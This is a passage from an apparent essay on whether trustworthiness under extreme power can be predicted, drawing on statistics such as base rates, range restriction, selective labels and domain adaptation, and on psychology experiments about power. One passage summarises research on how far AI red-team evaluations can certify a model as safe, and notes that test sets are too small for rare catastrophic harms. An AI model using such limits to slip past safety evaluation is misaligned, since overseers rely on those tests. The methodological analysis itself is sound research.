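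Using a polygraph to screen job applicants also requires inferring future conduct from past conduct of a different kind. An agency might, for example, treat past drug use as a sign that someone would later reveal secrets. The National Research Council found neither a plausible theory nor suitable evidence to support such inferences. It concluded that polygraph tests detect lies about specific incidents at rates well above chance, but that this did not justify using them for screening. The committee would be making a similar inference if it relied on a test that psychologists had validated on hospital directors.

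### When most candidates would fail

Spies are rare, so the main harm from screening for them falls on loyal employees who fail the test. People who would abuse extreme power may not be rare. If most candidates would abuse it, the error that matters is passing an untrustworthy one.

If 800 of 1,000 candidates would abuse the power, the council's hypothetical test at the 80 percent setting would catch 640 of them and let 160 through. It would also wrongly reject about 16 percent of the 200 trustworthy candidates, so about 168 of them would pass. Of the roughly 328 people who passed, 160 would abuse the power, or about 49 percent. The test would reduce the risk from 80 percent, but the committee would still be giving extreme power to someone almost as likely to abuse it as not.

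If only 10 of the 1,000 candidates would abuse the power, the same test would pass 2 of them along with 832 trustworthy people, so about 0.24 percent of those who pass would be abusers. The risk from someone who passes could therefore be 49 percent or 0.24 percent, depending on a base rate that nobody has measured for extreme power.

A better test could make up for a bad base rate, but the committee would have to know that it was better. If 800 of the 1,000 candidates were abusers and the test still passed 168 of the 200 trustworthy ones, it could pass only one or two abusers while keeping the risk among those who pass near 1 percent. It would therefore have to catch about 99.8 percent of the abusers. By the zero-failure formula, showing this would take about 1,400 people who had abused such power, and the test would have to have identified every one of them beforehand.

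### Failures common enough to learn from

A small sample can show that a kind of power is dangerous. If half of all holders abused it, the chance that ten independent holders would all behave well would be less than one in a thousand. But ten cases are far too few to show that any kind of power is safe.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates the limits of tests in which people try to provoke harmful answers from AI models. If an unsafe model would give a harmful answer to one prompt in a hundred, 299 prompts with no harmful answers are enough to keep the chance of wrongly certifying it below 5 percent. One common public test set has 520 prompts. That set is less informative about rarer harms, because a clean result on all 520 reduces the odds of a one-in-1,000 rate over a one-in-2,000 rate by less than a quarter. For the rarest catastrophic harms,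 Kaur finds existing test sets too small by several orders of magnitude.

Large samples are also unnecessary when a test separates safe from unsafe cases sharply. Kaur's illustrative procedure provokes harm from 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones, so a single failure to provoke harm divides the odds that a model is unsafe by nine. A well-designed temptation might do the same for people. But someone would first have to know how often it provokes harm from safe and unsafe people, and for extreme power those rates would have to come from people who had held it.

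Attempts by heads of government to overstay a term limit are common enough to study. Researchers at the University of Virginia School of Law examined 234 incumbents in 106 countries between 2000 and 2019 and found that about a third of elected presidents tried to stay beyond their terms. At that rate, a random group of ten presidents would have a 98% chance of including at least one who tried. Researchers could therefore compare many presidents who tried to stay with many who left on time, and check whether anything measurable before an election predicts the difference. But about a third of the attempts failed, so these were presidents whom others could still stop.

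## Outcomes are seen only for those who were chosen

The fourth premise is that past holders of great power were not a fair sample of the people who might receive it, although the calculations about clean records assumed they were. Kings, dictators and presidents inherited power, won it or seized it, and nobody knows how the people who lost the contest, or never entered it, would have ruled. Even a long list of past holders, with a test score for each, could therefore mislead the committee about how well its test works.

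### How selection weakens a correlation

Suppose every adult had taken an integrity test, and the scores had a correlation of .50 with how well people would use great power. That would be higher than any of the 2022 estimates for hiring methods. If only the top 1 percent of scorers received power, a historian comparing their scores with their conduct would find a correlation of about .18. The drop is an example of *range restriction*, which distorts a measured correlation when researchers observe only a narrow, selected part of the population.

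A scatter plot shows where it comes from. Each dot is a person, with test score on the horizontal axis and conduct on the vertical axis. Both are scaled to have a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1 in the whole population. If their correlation is ρ, the best-fitting straight line rises by ρ for each extra unit of test score, and the dots scatter around it with a variance (the squared standard deviation) of 1 − ρ².

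Selecting people with high scores cuts off the left side of the plot. The line keeps its slope and the dots scatter around it as much as before, but the scores now have a smaller standard deviation, *u*. The total variance in conduct falls to 1 − ρ² + ρ²*u*². A correlation equals the slope times the spread of the scores, divided by the spread of conduct, so among the selected it is

*r* = ρ*u* / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²*u*²).

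If scores follow the bell curve, *u* for the top 1 percent is about 0.31, and the formula gives 0.155/0.88, or about .18. Other cut-offs give these results.

| Who receives power | Spread of their scores (*u*) | Correlation among them (*r*) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1.00 | .50 |
| Top half | 0.60 | .33 |
| Top 10% | 0.41 | .23 |
| Top 1% | 0.31 | .18 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.26 | .15 |

A study needs about 30 people for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .50, but about 240 for one of .18. By weakening the correlation, selection makes a short list of rulers even less informative than its length suggests.

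*Direct Selection*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, shows the effect in the scores of 668 people who took both the SAT and the ACT, the two main American college admissions tests. The correlation between the two scores is .66 for the whole group but .43 for those who scored above 1200 on the SAT, close to the .41 that the formula predicts.

Range restriction can also make a good test look useless. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* quotes the psychologist Cyril Burt, who called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an entrance examination by how well it ranks the students who got in. Similarly, if historians found almost no correlation between emperors' reputations before taking office and their conduct afterwards, reputation might still have been useful for keeping the worst men out.

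### Running the formula backwards

If the weakening follows a formula, a researcher can try to undo it:

ρ = (*r*/*u*) / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²/*u*²).

Psychologists call this correction Thorndike's Case II. From a correlation of .18 and a *u* of 0.31, it recovers the original correlation of about .50. For the SAT and ACT scores, it gives .68, close to the true .66.

The correction magnifies chance errors along with the correlation. If the historian found a correlation of .18 among 30 rulers, the usual 95 percent confidence interval would run from −.19 to .51. After correction, it would run from −.53 to .88. With an interval that wide, the test could be an excellent guide to character, or high scorers could be markedly worse rulers.

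*Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated*, by Gross and Fleischman, gives the conditions under which the correction for range restriction is exact. The relation between scores and outcomes must be a straight line, outcomes must scatter equally around that line at every score, and selection must depend on the scores alone.

A straight-line relationship between test scores and conduct is doubtful for rulers. A test of conscience might separate cruel people from ordinary ones without separating decent people from saints. Gross and Fleischman note that such lines often flatten at extreme scores. If people had been given power because they scored high, all the data would come from that extreme, and the correction would apply the slope there to everyone else.

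If the outcome is whether someone abused power, it can't have equal scatter at every test score unless the test predicts nothing. The variance is 0.25 among people with a 50 percent chance of abusing power, but about 0.05 among people with a 5 percent chance. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* notes that researchers had studied Thorndike's corrections widely for graded outcomes, but not for yes-or-no ones.

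Gross and Fleischman tested what happens when the correction's conditions fail. They had complete test records for 913 schoolchildren, so they could simulate selecting some of them, apply the correction and compare the result with the true correlation. When selection did not rest on the predictor alone, errors reached 37 percent even with 70 percent of the children selected. In five of their six data sets, the corrected figure was still closer to the truth than the uncorrected one. In the sixth, where the regression line steepened and the scatter around it shrank at high scores, the correction nearly always made the estimate worse.

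The correction usually helps. *A Missing Data Approach* cites research finding that corrected correlations are less biased than uncorrected ones, even under many violations of the correction's assumptions. But it adds that the correction is generally less accurate when a smaller share of people is selected, and societies select a tiny share of their members to rule.

### Rulers chosen for something else

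The requirement that selection depend on the predictor alone causes the most trouble. Le and Schmidt (2006) call Case II by far the most widely used correction, but it suits only this kind of selection. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, call such selection "exceedingly rare" even in hiring, where employers also consider résumés and a manager's impressions. No ruler has come to power through a test of integrity. Parties choose leaders partly for their charm, armies back the commander who can win, dynasties pass power on by birth, and almost everyone who competes for power has to want it.

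Suppose that the integrity test has a correlation of .30 with good conduct in power. Ambition has a correlation of −.50 with the test scores and also −.50 with good conduct, and the most ambitious 1 percent get power. Selecting on ambition narrows the spread of test scores indirectly. *Indirect Selection*, from the same textbook, gives the relation, which can be written as

*u*ₓ = √(1 − ρ²(1 − *u*²)),

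where ρ is the correlation between ambition and the test, *u* is the spread of ambition among the selected, and *u*ₓ is the spread of their test scores. Here *u*ₓ is 0.88, so the rulers' scores are nearly as varied as everyone else's.

The test's correlation with conduct nevertheless falls from .30 to about .10 among rulers, because part of it came from differences in ambition, and the rulers are all very ambitious. The Case II correction would raise .10 only to .11, because the spread of test scores has hardly narrowed. If ambition correlated −.60 with both the test and conduct, the test's correlation with conduct among rulers would even be slightly negative. A historian would then find that rulers with more honest scores behaved slightly worse, although in the population as a whole people with such scores would behave better.

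Other formulas can handle selection on a third trait. Case III requires data on how that trait is related to both the test and the outcome. Case IV requires only the spread of test scores before and after selection, but *Revisiting Case IV* points out that it also relies on an untestable assumption that the hidden basis of selection has no further relation to the outcome once test scores are taken into account. For rulers, this would mean that if we knew their test scores, also knowing how ambitious, charming or ruthless they were would not help us predict their conduct.

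All these corrections also require a population to compare the selected people with. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* notes that employees should be compared with everyone who applied, and that applicants have already selected themselves by judging their own ability and experience. The applicants for emperor are even harder to identify, because they might have been all Romans, all senators or only men with an army.

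People also drop out after they are chosen. According to the National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991), the only people available for a study of how well a predictor forecasts job performance are usually those who were selected partly on that predictor and then stayed long enough to have their performance measured. Roman emperors often did not reign long enough to be judged, and a historian who left out short reigns like Otho's would have a sample skewed toward rulers who were good at surviving.

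### The dispute over hiring tests

Personnel psychologists still disagree about these corrections, even though they have far better data than historians of tyranny. For more than two decades, many relied on a 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) lowered many of its estimates in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, arguing that researchers had often overcorrected for range restriction. The table compares average correlations with job performance.

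| Selection method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Work sample tests | .54 | .33 |
| Structured interviews | .51 | .42 |
| Cognitive ability tests | .51 | .31 |
| Job knowledge tests | .48 | .40 |
| Integrity tests | .41 | .31 |
| Unstructured interviews | .38 | .19 |

Some of the changes come from newer data. Of these methods, integrity tests come closest to what the committee wants, but their correlations vary a lot around the revised average. Sackett and colleagues estimate that the correlation would be .05 or lower in about one setting in ten.

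Sackett and colleagues base their argument about overcorrection on how researchers collected the data. About 80 percent of the studies tested current employees, who had rarely been hired using the test under study. But the correction factors mostly came from studies of job applicants, where employers had often used the test to hire, which narrows the spread of scores much more. If a firm hires the top 30 percent of applicants by a method that correlates .50 with the test, the spread of test scores among those hired is about 90 percent of the spread among all applicants, according to the formula for indirect selection, so only a small correction is needed. Sackett and colleagues recommend making no correction without a credible estimate of the narrowing, and acknowledging that the uncorrected result is probably too low.

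Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, replied that a correlation as high as .90 between the hiring method and the test is not implausible, and that hiring 30 percent of applicants or fewer is not extreme. With that correlation and 30 percent hired, the spread of test scores among those hired would be about 64 percent of the spread among applicants, enough for a large correction. Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, added that studies of current employees by definition lack data on the applicants' spread, and that this lack of data does not mean there was no range restriction. They would estimate the applicants' spread from national test norms, adjusted downwards.

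Sackett's group replied in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* (2023) that they favor correction whenever the necessary information exists. The studies behind the published averages usually lack that information, and the group considers the critics' examples of severe restriction uncommon.

The two sides cannot settle the matter by looking up the missing number. Much of the evidence on cognitive ability comes from studies of the General Aptitude Test Battery, which US employment offices used for career guidance. Hunter estimated that the spread of employees' scores in an older set of those studies was 67 percent of the spread among applicants. In *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues report that later researchers applied Hunter's analysis to the technical reports behind those studies and got 77 percent. With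 a further adjustment, Sackett's group gets 86 percent. Correcting an observed correlation of .25 would give .36, .32 or .29, depending on the figure used.

The choice of outcome can matter more than the correction for range restriction. Cucina and Hayes (2023), in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, reanalysed data from about a dozen early studies. Without that correction, cognitive ability had an average correlation of .27 with supervisors' ratings and .49 with tests in which employees performed job tasks. Historians have a similar problem when they disagree about whether a ruler's purge was an abuse of power or a defense against a coup.

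In *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025) called the revised ranking "flawed and misleading", partly because it compares corrected figures with uncorrected ones. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025) published a rebuttal later that year, *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation*. In *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions*, Schoen (2023) doubts that corrected figures should be used for selection at all.

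Experts disagree even when they have test scores and performance measures for tens of thousands of people, largely because they don't know enough about the applicants who weren't hired. The disagreement makes little practical difference to employers, because Sackett and colleagues calculate that combinations of common methods have an average correlation with performance of .47 on the new figures and .51 on the old ones. A grantor who must distinguish a 90 percent chance of trustworthiness from a 99 percent chance has much less room for error and no applicant scores to use.

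### Defendants whom judges never release

Even a perfect correction recovers only a correlation, but the committee also wants to know how often people like the volunteer, including those who never got the power, would abuse it.

American judges create a similar gap when they decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail. If a judge releases someone, the court learns whether that person returns for the hearing. If the judge detains them, nobody learns whether they would have returned. In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) studied how to compare algorithms with judges under these conditions. Computer scientists call recorded outcomes *labels*, and they call the labels *selective* when outcomes exist only for the cases a decision-maker approved. A related problem in medicine, verification bias, arises when only selected patients get the test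 that settles whether they have a disease. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces this problem to work from 1983.

Researchers cannot assume that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same criminal record. The judge may have seen something that is not in the file, such as a supportive family in the courtroom. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) explains that a model trained on released defendants estimates risk only for people whom a judge would release. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example in which training only on accepted cases can put a model arbitrarily far from the right solution.

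An army, party or family likewise helped past rulers into power, often for reasons we have no record of. If a ruler had the same test results as the volunteer, that ruler's conduct is evidence about people who have both those results and whatever else brought the ruler to power.

### Borrowing from the most lenient judge

Lakkaraju and colleagues get around part of the problem with a method they call *contraction*, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others.

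Suppose a court assigns cases at random and each judge hears 1,000 defendants. The most lenient judge releases 900, and a stricter judge releases 700. To see how an algorithm would perform at the stricter judge's release rate, researchers take the 900 people the lenient judge released and remove the 200 that the algorithm rates riskiest. The court knows what happened to the remaining 700 because the lenient judge released them. If 60 of them failed to return, compared with 85 of the 700 the stricter judge released, the algorithm did better. The comparison is fair because random assignment means the two judges' defendants differ only by chance, even in traits the court didn't record.

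Contraction can only remove people from the lenient judge's list. It cannot show what would happen if the court released 950, because nobody knows how the extra 50 would have behaved. If nobody has held a power, no grantor has chosen anyone for it, so there is no list to shorten. Where a few people have held great power, the list is very short, and nobody assigned candidates to grantors at random.

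Hereditary monarchy may be the nearest thing to a lenient judge, because it gives power to an eldest son whether or not anyone thinks he deserves it. A historian could ask which heirs a given test would have rejected, and then see how they ruled. That would be better evidence than a list of successful usurpers. But heirs come from a few families and grow up at court, and the test could use only the surviving records of their childhoods. Classical Athens chose most of its magistrates by lot, which is even less selective, but these magistrates usually served for one year on boards of ten and faced an audit afterwards.

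De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that standard corrections for selection require every kind of case to have some chance of being let through. If judges never release people accused of murder, the data contain no outcomes for them, and a model can only extrapolate from other defendants. They suggest treating the experts' judgment as correct wherever experts consistently refuse, and they tried this on records from a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using the first referral for each of 47,305 children. The assumption is reasonable if call workers consistently dismiss a certain kind of call because they know it is harmless. It would not help the committee, because nobody has ever received the power of a million fast copies, and treating that fact as a consistent expert refusal would mean labeling everyone untrustworthy without evidence.

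### How bad the missing cases could be

Researchers can still calculate limits without making assumptions about the missing outcomes. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, uses loan applications as an example. A lender knows which approved borrowers repaid, but not what rejected applicants would have done. At best, all the rejected applicants would have repaid, and at worst, all would have defaulted.

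Let *m* be the share of people whose outcomes are missing, and *f* the failure rate among the rest. The failure rate for the whole group then lies between (1 − *m*)*f* and (1 − *m*)*f* + *m*. If a judge releases 600 of 1,000 defendants and 60 of those released fail to return, the failure rate for all 1,000 is between 6 and 46 percent. The gap of 40 percentage points equals the share of defendants the judge detained. Releasing a larger share would narrow the gap, but collecting more cases at the same release rate would not.

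Suppose that 1,000 people in history would have had the volunteer's test results, that ten of them received great power and that one of the ten abused it. Because we don't know what the other 990 would have done, the abuse rate for the whole group could be anything from 0.1 to 99.1 percent. D'Amour describes how combining data from two sets of decision-makers, such as cautious and permissive loan officers, can narrow such a range more than data from the more permissive set alone. But even if every army, party and dynasty in the example pooled its choices, those 990 outcomes would still be missing.

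Assumptions can narrow the range. In the bail example, one might assume that detained defendants would fail at least as often as released ones, and at most twice as often. That assumption is plausible because judges try to detain the riskier people, and it puts the overall rate between 10 and 14 percent. For rulers, even the direction of the difference is unclear. Those who lost or stayed out would have ruled better than the winners if contests for power favor ruthless people, but worse if parties and electorates weed out the worst candidates. If we assume that the 990 would have abused power between half and twice as often as the ten who received it, the overall rate is between about 5 and 20 percent, but nearly all of that precision comes from the assumption.

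### Choosing at random

To prevent this problem, *Predictive validities* (2009), a critique of how testing organizations justify university admissions tests, proposes giving the test to a random sample of applicants and admitting all of them, whatever their scores. A year later, the university would have grades for students across the full range of scores and would not need to correct for selection. Letting luck decide who gets a place raises an ethical question, but a student who fails can leave, and the university can go back to choosing whom it admits.

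A grantor can also learn by being generous at first. In *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, Wei (2021) works out how a decision-maker, such as a lender, should balance the losses incurred while learning against later benefits. When the decision-maker has no information to tell cases apart, the best policy is to accept them readily at first and become stricter as outcomes come in. Learning this way means accepting early failures, and while a lender can absorb many of them, a grantor of extreme power may not survive one.

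## Whether conduct with little power predicts conduct with much

Nobody can safely test candidates by giving them extreme power, but many people hold lesser power, and many of their failures are public. A committee could study thousands of hospital directors, mayors and managers, learn which test results and records distinguished the honest ones, and apply those predictors to its volunteer. According to premise 5, this method succeeds only if the predictors work the same way at both levels of power, and the committee cannot learn whether they do from data on the lower level.

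### Different cases or a different relation

Suppose that hospital directors take an integrity test. In small hospitals, 80 percent pass, and researchers later find misconduct by 2 percent of those who passed and 10 percent of those who failed, or 3.6 percent overall. In large hospitals, only half of the directors pass. If the misconduct rates for those who pass and those who fail are the same there, the expected overall rate is 6 percent. Researchers can calculate this without observing anyone's conduct in a large hospital. A difference between the conditions of testing and the conditions of use is called a distribution shift. This kind, in which the cases differ but the relation between predictor and outcome stays the same, is called *covariate shift*.

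Now suppose that the bigger budgets of large hospitals also tempt people who passed the test, so that 8 percent of them misbehave. The true rate is then 9 percent, not the calculated 6 percent. The relation between test results and conduct has changed, which Tian (2024), in a set of lecture slides, calls *posterior drift*. To discover this, researchers would have to observe how directors of large hospitals behave, which they had hoped to avoid.

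The usual correction for covariate shift weights each recorded case by the share of such cases in the new setting divided by their share in the records. If 1 percent of the records concern directors with more than 5,000 employees, and all the posts to be filled are of that size, each of those records counts a hundred times. The estimate then depends on very few people. If there are no such records, the calculation divides by zero. The correction therefore works only if every kind of case in the new setting also occurs in the records.

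If the records contain no cases of extreme power, a grantor cannot predict conduct under it merely by assuming that a single law connects power and test scores to conduct at every level of power. That assumption treats power as one more feature of a case, alongside the test score. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) points out that when no case appears in both of two settings, any pattern of outcomes is consistent with the same relation holding in both.

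### Two curves that fit the same data

Suppose we had perfect records of every leader who ever had power over up to 1,000 people, and none of anyone with more. In these records, the chance of serious misconduct is 2 percent for leaders with power over one person, and it rises by one percentage point with each tenfold increase in the number of people. Two curves fit the records equally well. Beyond 1,000 people, Curve A continues the same slow rise, while Curve B rises by 25 percentage points with each tenfold increase.

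| People affected | Misconduct on curve A | Misconduct on curve B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 3% |
| 100 | 4% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 6% | 30% |
| 100,000 | 7% | 55% |
| 1,000,000 | 8% | 80% |

Both curves give every existing record the same probability, so by Bayes' theorem the records cannot change the odds between them. A committee that initially thought the two curves equally likely would put the risk from a candidate with power over a million people at 44 percent, and studying ten million more leaders of small groups would not change that estimate.

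A smooth curve can give almost the same values as curve B. It avoids the sudden bend that, along with B's greater complexity, would lead many scientists to prefer curve A. One such curve adds 72 × *N*²/(*N*² + 10¹⁰) percentage points to curve A, where *N* is the number of people affected. This adds about 71 points at a million people and less than a hundredth of a point at 1,000. Researchers would need records of about 70 million leaders, each with power over 1,000 people, to have a good chance of noticing such a small difference.

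Assuming that the simplest pattern will continue is more reliable when we understand why it should. Water expands smoothly as it warms from 20 to 80 degrees Celsius, and someone who had only those measurements would not predict steam. It is plausible that conduct also changes at some level of power, because someone who leads a thousand people usually answers to somebody else, and at some higher level leaders no longer do.

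Real records include leaders with power over far more than 1,000 people, such as presidents, who affect many millions. But courts, parliaments or rivals could have stopped most of those presidents. The two curves could just as well agree for every leader whom others can stop and diverge only for leaders whom nobody can stop.

### The term that requires new outcomes

Machine-learning researchers have the same difficulty whenever they train a program on one kind of data and use it on another, for example when they train a spam filter on some people's email and give it to a new user. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how much worse such a program can do. Leaving out an allowance for sampling error, it is

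error in the new setting ≤ error in the old setting + ½*d* + λ.

For the committee, the program would be a rule that classifies candidates as trustworthy or untrustworthy, and its error would be the share of candidates it misclassifies. The committee can use existing records to measure that error in the old setting.

The quantity *d* measures how different the candidates in the two settings look. Two rules that the committee might use can disagree more often about candidates in one setting than in the other. The largest such gap for any pair of rules is ½*d*, which lies between 0 and 1. Estimating *d* requires test results from both settings but no outcomes. In practice, researchers approximate it by training a program to tell old cases from new ones. The better the program does, the larger the estimate.

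λ is the error rate in the old setting plus the error rate in the new one, for the single rule that does best across both. The second rate depends on how people behaved in the new setting, so no one can estimate λ without outcomes from there.

To apply the bound to the two curves, suppose the committee can't measure anything that distinguishes the candidates, so it can only trust everyone or trust no one. These two rules disagree about every candidate in both settings, so *d* is zero. Trusting everyone is wrong for 5 percent of leaders with power over 1,000 people. On curve A, it is wrong for 8 percent of those with power over a million, so λ is 0.05 + 0.08 = 0.13, and the bound on the error is 18 percent. On curve B, it is wrong for 80 percent of them, so λ is 0.85 and the bound is 90 percent. Everything the committee can measure is the same on both curves.

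Ben-David and colleagues expect λ to be small in the applications they consider, because people mostly agree about what counts as spam and the grammar of a language is largely the same in different kinds of documents. The committee would need a comparable reason to think that whatever makes people honest when they run a hospital also makes them honest when they hold extreme power.

The impossibility theorems show that no method can do without λ if it has no outcomes from the new setting, even if the cases look alike and the relation between predictor and outcome is unchanged. The proof places the old cases at odd-numbered points along a line and gives them all the same outcome. The new cases lie at the even-numbered points in between. In one possible world they share the old outcome, and in another they all have the opposite one. The method receives identical data in both worlds, so its error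 rates in the two add up to 100 percent, and in at least one of them it is wrong at least half the time.

This pattern is contrived, since nobody expects trustworthiness to switch on and off each time a leader gains one more follower. Ben-David and colleagues also prove that a small λ is not enough if the new cases look very different from the old ones, which is closer to the committee's situation. In two of their examples, only a few records resemble the new cases. Giving those records extra weight reduces the error rate from 100 percent to almost zero in one example and raises it from zero to almost 100 percent in the other. Relying mainly on the few rulers who came closest to extreme power could likewise make the committee's predictions much better or much worse.

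### What would justify carrying a result over

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complain that researchers list reasons why a finding might not apply elsewhere because doing so makes them look prudent, and that they rarely state the assumptions under which it *would* apply. The same complaint could be made about premise 5, so we should ask which assumptions would let us predict conduct with much power from conduct with little.

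In one of their examples, a trial in Los Angeles measures how a treatment affects people of each age, and researchers want to know its average effect in New York, where people are older. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, they can use

P\*(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ P(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) P\*(*z*).

Here *y* is the outcome, do(*x*) means giving everyone the treatment, *z* is age, and asterisks mark New York. The formula averages the Los Angeles results for each age over the age distribution of New York.

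Whether this is right depends on causes as well as statistics. Pearl and Bareinboim therefore draw a diagram of what affects what, and mark every variable that may come about differently in the two cities. The formula is valid if researchers have measured a set of traits, present before treatment, that accounts for all the marked differences, so that among people with the same traits, the city doesn't help predict how someone will respond. If the cities may differ directly in how the outcome comes about, no such set exists. If they may differ in everything, nothing carries over, and researchers have to start again in New York.

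The committee would need to argue that extreme power affects conduct only through conditions that also occur elsewhere, such as flattery or a lack of supervision. Studying those conditions would be a reasonable research program. If lack of supervision explained the whole effect of extreme power, for instance, psychologists could learn a lot from how people with little power behave when nobody is watching. But data on people with ordinary power cannot confirm that nothing else matters, because that is a claim about extreme power.

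Indirect measures are harder to use. Suppose the researchers had recorded language skill instead of age, and New Yorkers scored differently. The researchers should adjust the result if the scores differ because New Yorkers are older, but not if New Yorkers merely acquire the skill earlier in life. The data could look the same in both cases. A clean record is a similarly indirect measure of honesty. Ministers might have cleaner records than mayors because they are more honest or because they have better lawyers, and the right way to use those records depends on which explanation is true.

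### From one follower to three

In many experiments on power, participants remember or imagine having it. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues instead gave students control over other students' money (*Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, 2015).

For Study 1, the experimenters recruited 478 people from business classes at a Swiss university and randomly chose 162 as leaders. Each leader made one anonymous decision, with the followers in the same room. A leader with one follower started with 220 points and the follower with 190, which the experimenters later exchanged for cash. The leader could leave this unchanged, give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or gain 50 while the follower lost 60. Some leaders had a fourth option, to gain 150 while the follower lost 180. Some had three followers instead of one. Their harmful choices gained them the same amounts, and the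 followers shared the loss.

The table shows the predicted probability that a leader would choose a harmful option.

| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| Three followers | 0.61 | 0.78 |

Because the experimenters assigned leaders to these conditions at random, the figures also show that good conduct in the weakest position was a poor predictor of good conduct in the strongest in this experiment. Out of 100 such leaders, about 61 would behave well with one follower and three options, but only 22 would with three followers and four options. So at least 39 of the 61, or nearly two-thirds, would have behaved badly with more power. This record is only a single decision, though, and a longer one would be more informative.

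The added power also changed the temptation. The fourth option tripled what a leader could gain by harming others, so some leaders may have responded to the money rather than the extra choice. Adding followers made the harm look smaller because it spread the same loss over three people. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge the second problem and compare it to officials who take a little from each of many taxpayers. Extreme power would probably bring both changes too, but the experiment cannot show how much of the effect came from power itself.

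In Study 2, 168 students acted as leaders over 15 rounds. Weeks earlier, they had filled in a personality questionnaire that included a measure of honesty. Before anyone knew who would lead, the experimenters asked all participants what a responsible leader should do, then told them that only about 3 percent had endorsed the harmful option. Every leader began with one follower and three options. After five rounds, 72 leaders received two more followers, and after ten rounds they also received the fourth, more harmful option. The other 96 kept one follower and three options throughout.

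Among leaders whose power grew, the predicted probability of choosing a harmful option in all five rounds of a stage rose from 0.20 to 0.25 and then to 0.39. Among the other leaders, it stayed between 0.13 and 0.15. Many leaders who had said beforehand that a responsible leader would not choose the harmful option later did so themselves. In this group, only 19 percent of those with added power never chose a harmful option in the last ten rounds, compared with 47 percent of those without added power.

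Leaders with higher honesty scores misbehaved less at the start (standardized coefficient −0.33), but their honesty did not weaken the effect of added power. The researchers had expected it to, partly because earlier experiments had found that power made people with a weak moral identity more selfish. With only 168 leaders, the study could easily have missed a modest protective effect. And if honest leaders started out better and then worsened at the same rate as everyone else, they would still have ended up better than dishonest ones. The test might then rank candidates correctly at both levels of power but greatly underestimate how many would misbehave at the higher one, which would make it good enough for choosing between two candidates but not for deciding whether to grant the power at all.

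Added power increased misconduct more than twice as much among leaders with high testosterone as among those with low testosterone. So some traits may predict how people respond to power, but a grantor would want to see this result repeated before relying on it.

All of this evidence concerns leaders with very little power. In Study 2, 100 points were worth $2, so the worst abuse earned a leader an extra $3 per round and cost each follower $1.20. Going from one follower to three triples the number of people affected, whereas going from three to a million multiplies it by more than 300,000.

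Extrapolating the bad news would be equally wrong. If every further tripling of followers had the same effect in the researchers' statistical model as the step from one to three, about 97 percent of leaders with 81 followers would choose the harmful option. Many managers have 81 subordinates, and it is hard to believe that nearly all of them would cheat their staff for a small bonus. Managers have bosses, and their staff know who they are. The relation between the number of followers and harmful choices changes somewhere between the laboratory and the office, and the experiment does not show where.

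### What hundreds of studies of power add

Psychologists have mostly explained such results with a theory that Dacher Keltner and colleagues proposed in 2003. It holds that power makes people pay attention to rewards and act on their impulses, while a lack of power makes them watchful and inhibited. *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), a meta-analysis led by Tyler Sabey, tested this using 1,712 results from 813 samples and 269,534 participants. The theory held up well. Power was more strongly linked to boldness than to reduced caution, and most of its influence on behavior came through its effect on emotion.

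In the W. P. Carey School of Business's *Why power makes people bolder*, Sabey says that power "is like caffeine" because it strengthens whatever is already there. Studies link power to helping others and speaking up, but also to aggression, risky decisions and sexual harassment.

Experiments on cheating fit this idea. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Grigorios Lamprinakos describes two in which participants wrote down either favorable or unfavorable thoughts about cheating and then recalled a time when they had felt powerful or powerless. In one, online workers could exaggerate how many problems they had solved in order to win up to $4. Feeling powerful made people cheat more after favorable thoughts and less after unfavorable ones.

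If power only amplifies existing traits, the committee has some reason for optimism, because a person's conduct with little power would at least show which way more power would push them. But Study 2 by Bendahan and colleagues counts against a simple version of this view. If power amplified honesty, the conduct of honest and dishonest leaders should have diverged as their power increased, and the study found no sign of that. Amplification would also magnify small faults nobody had noticed. Someone slightly vindictive may do no visible harm as a hospital director, who can rarely act on a grudge.

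Power may also have opposite effects in different situations, which cancel out on average. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 results from 48 papers with 14,871 participants, and found that temporarily feeling powerful had no significant overall effect on helping, donating or cooperating. The individual results ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Participants who felt powerful were more helpful by 0.75 standard deviations when other people could see their behavior, and less helpful by 0.37 when others could not, although the second result could be due to chance.

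If that difference is real, it should worry anyone who judges candidates by their public conduct. But the figure for visible behavior is based on ten results, from groups of 17 to 69 people. Four of the ten may come from only two experiments, because an unpublished source and a published paper list the same group sizes and shares of women.

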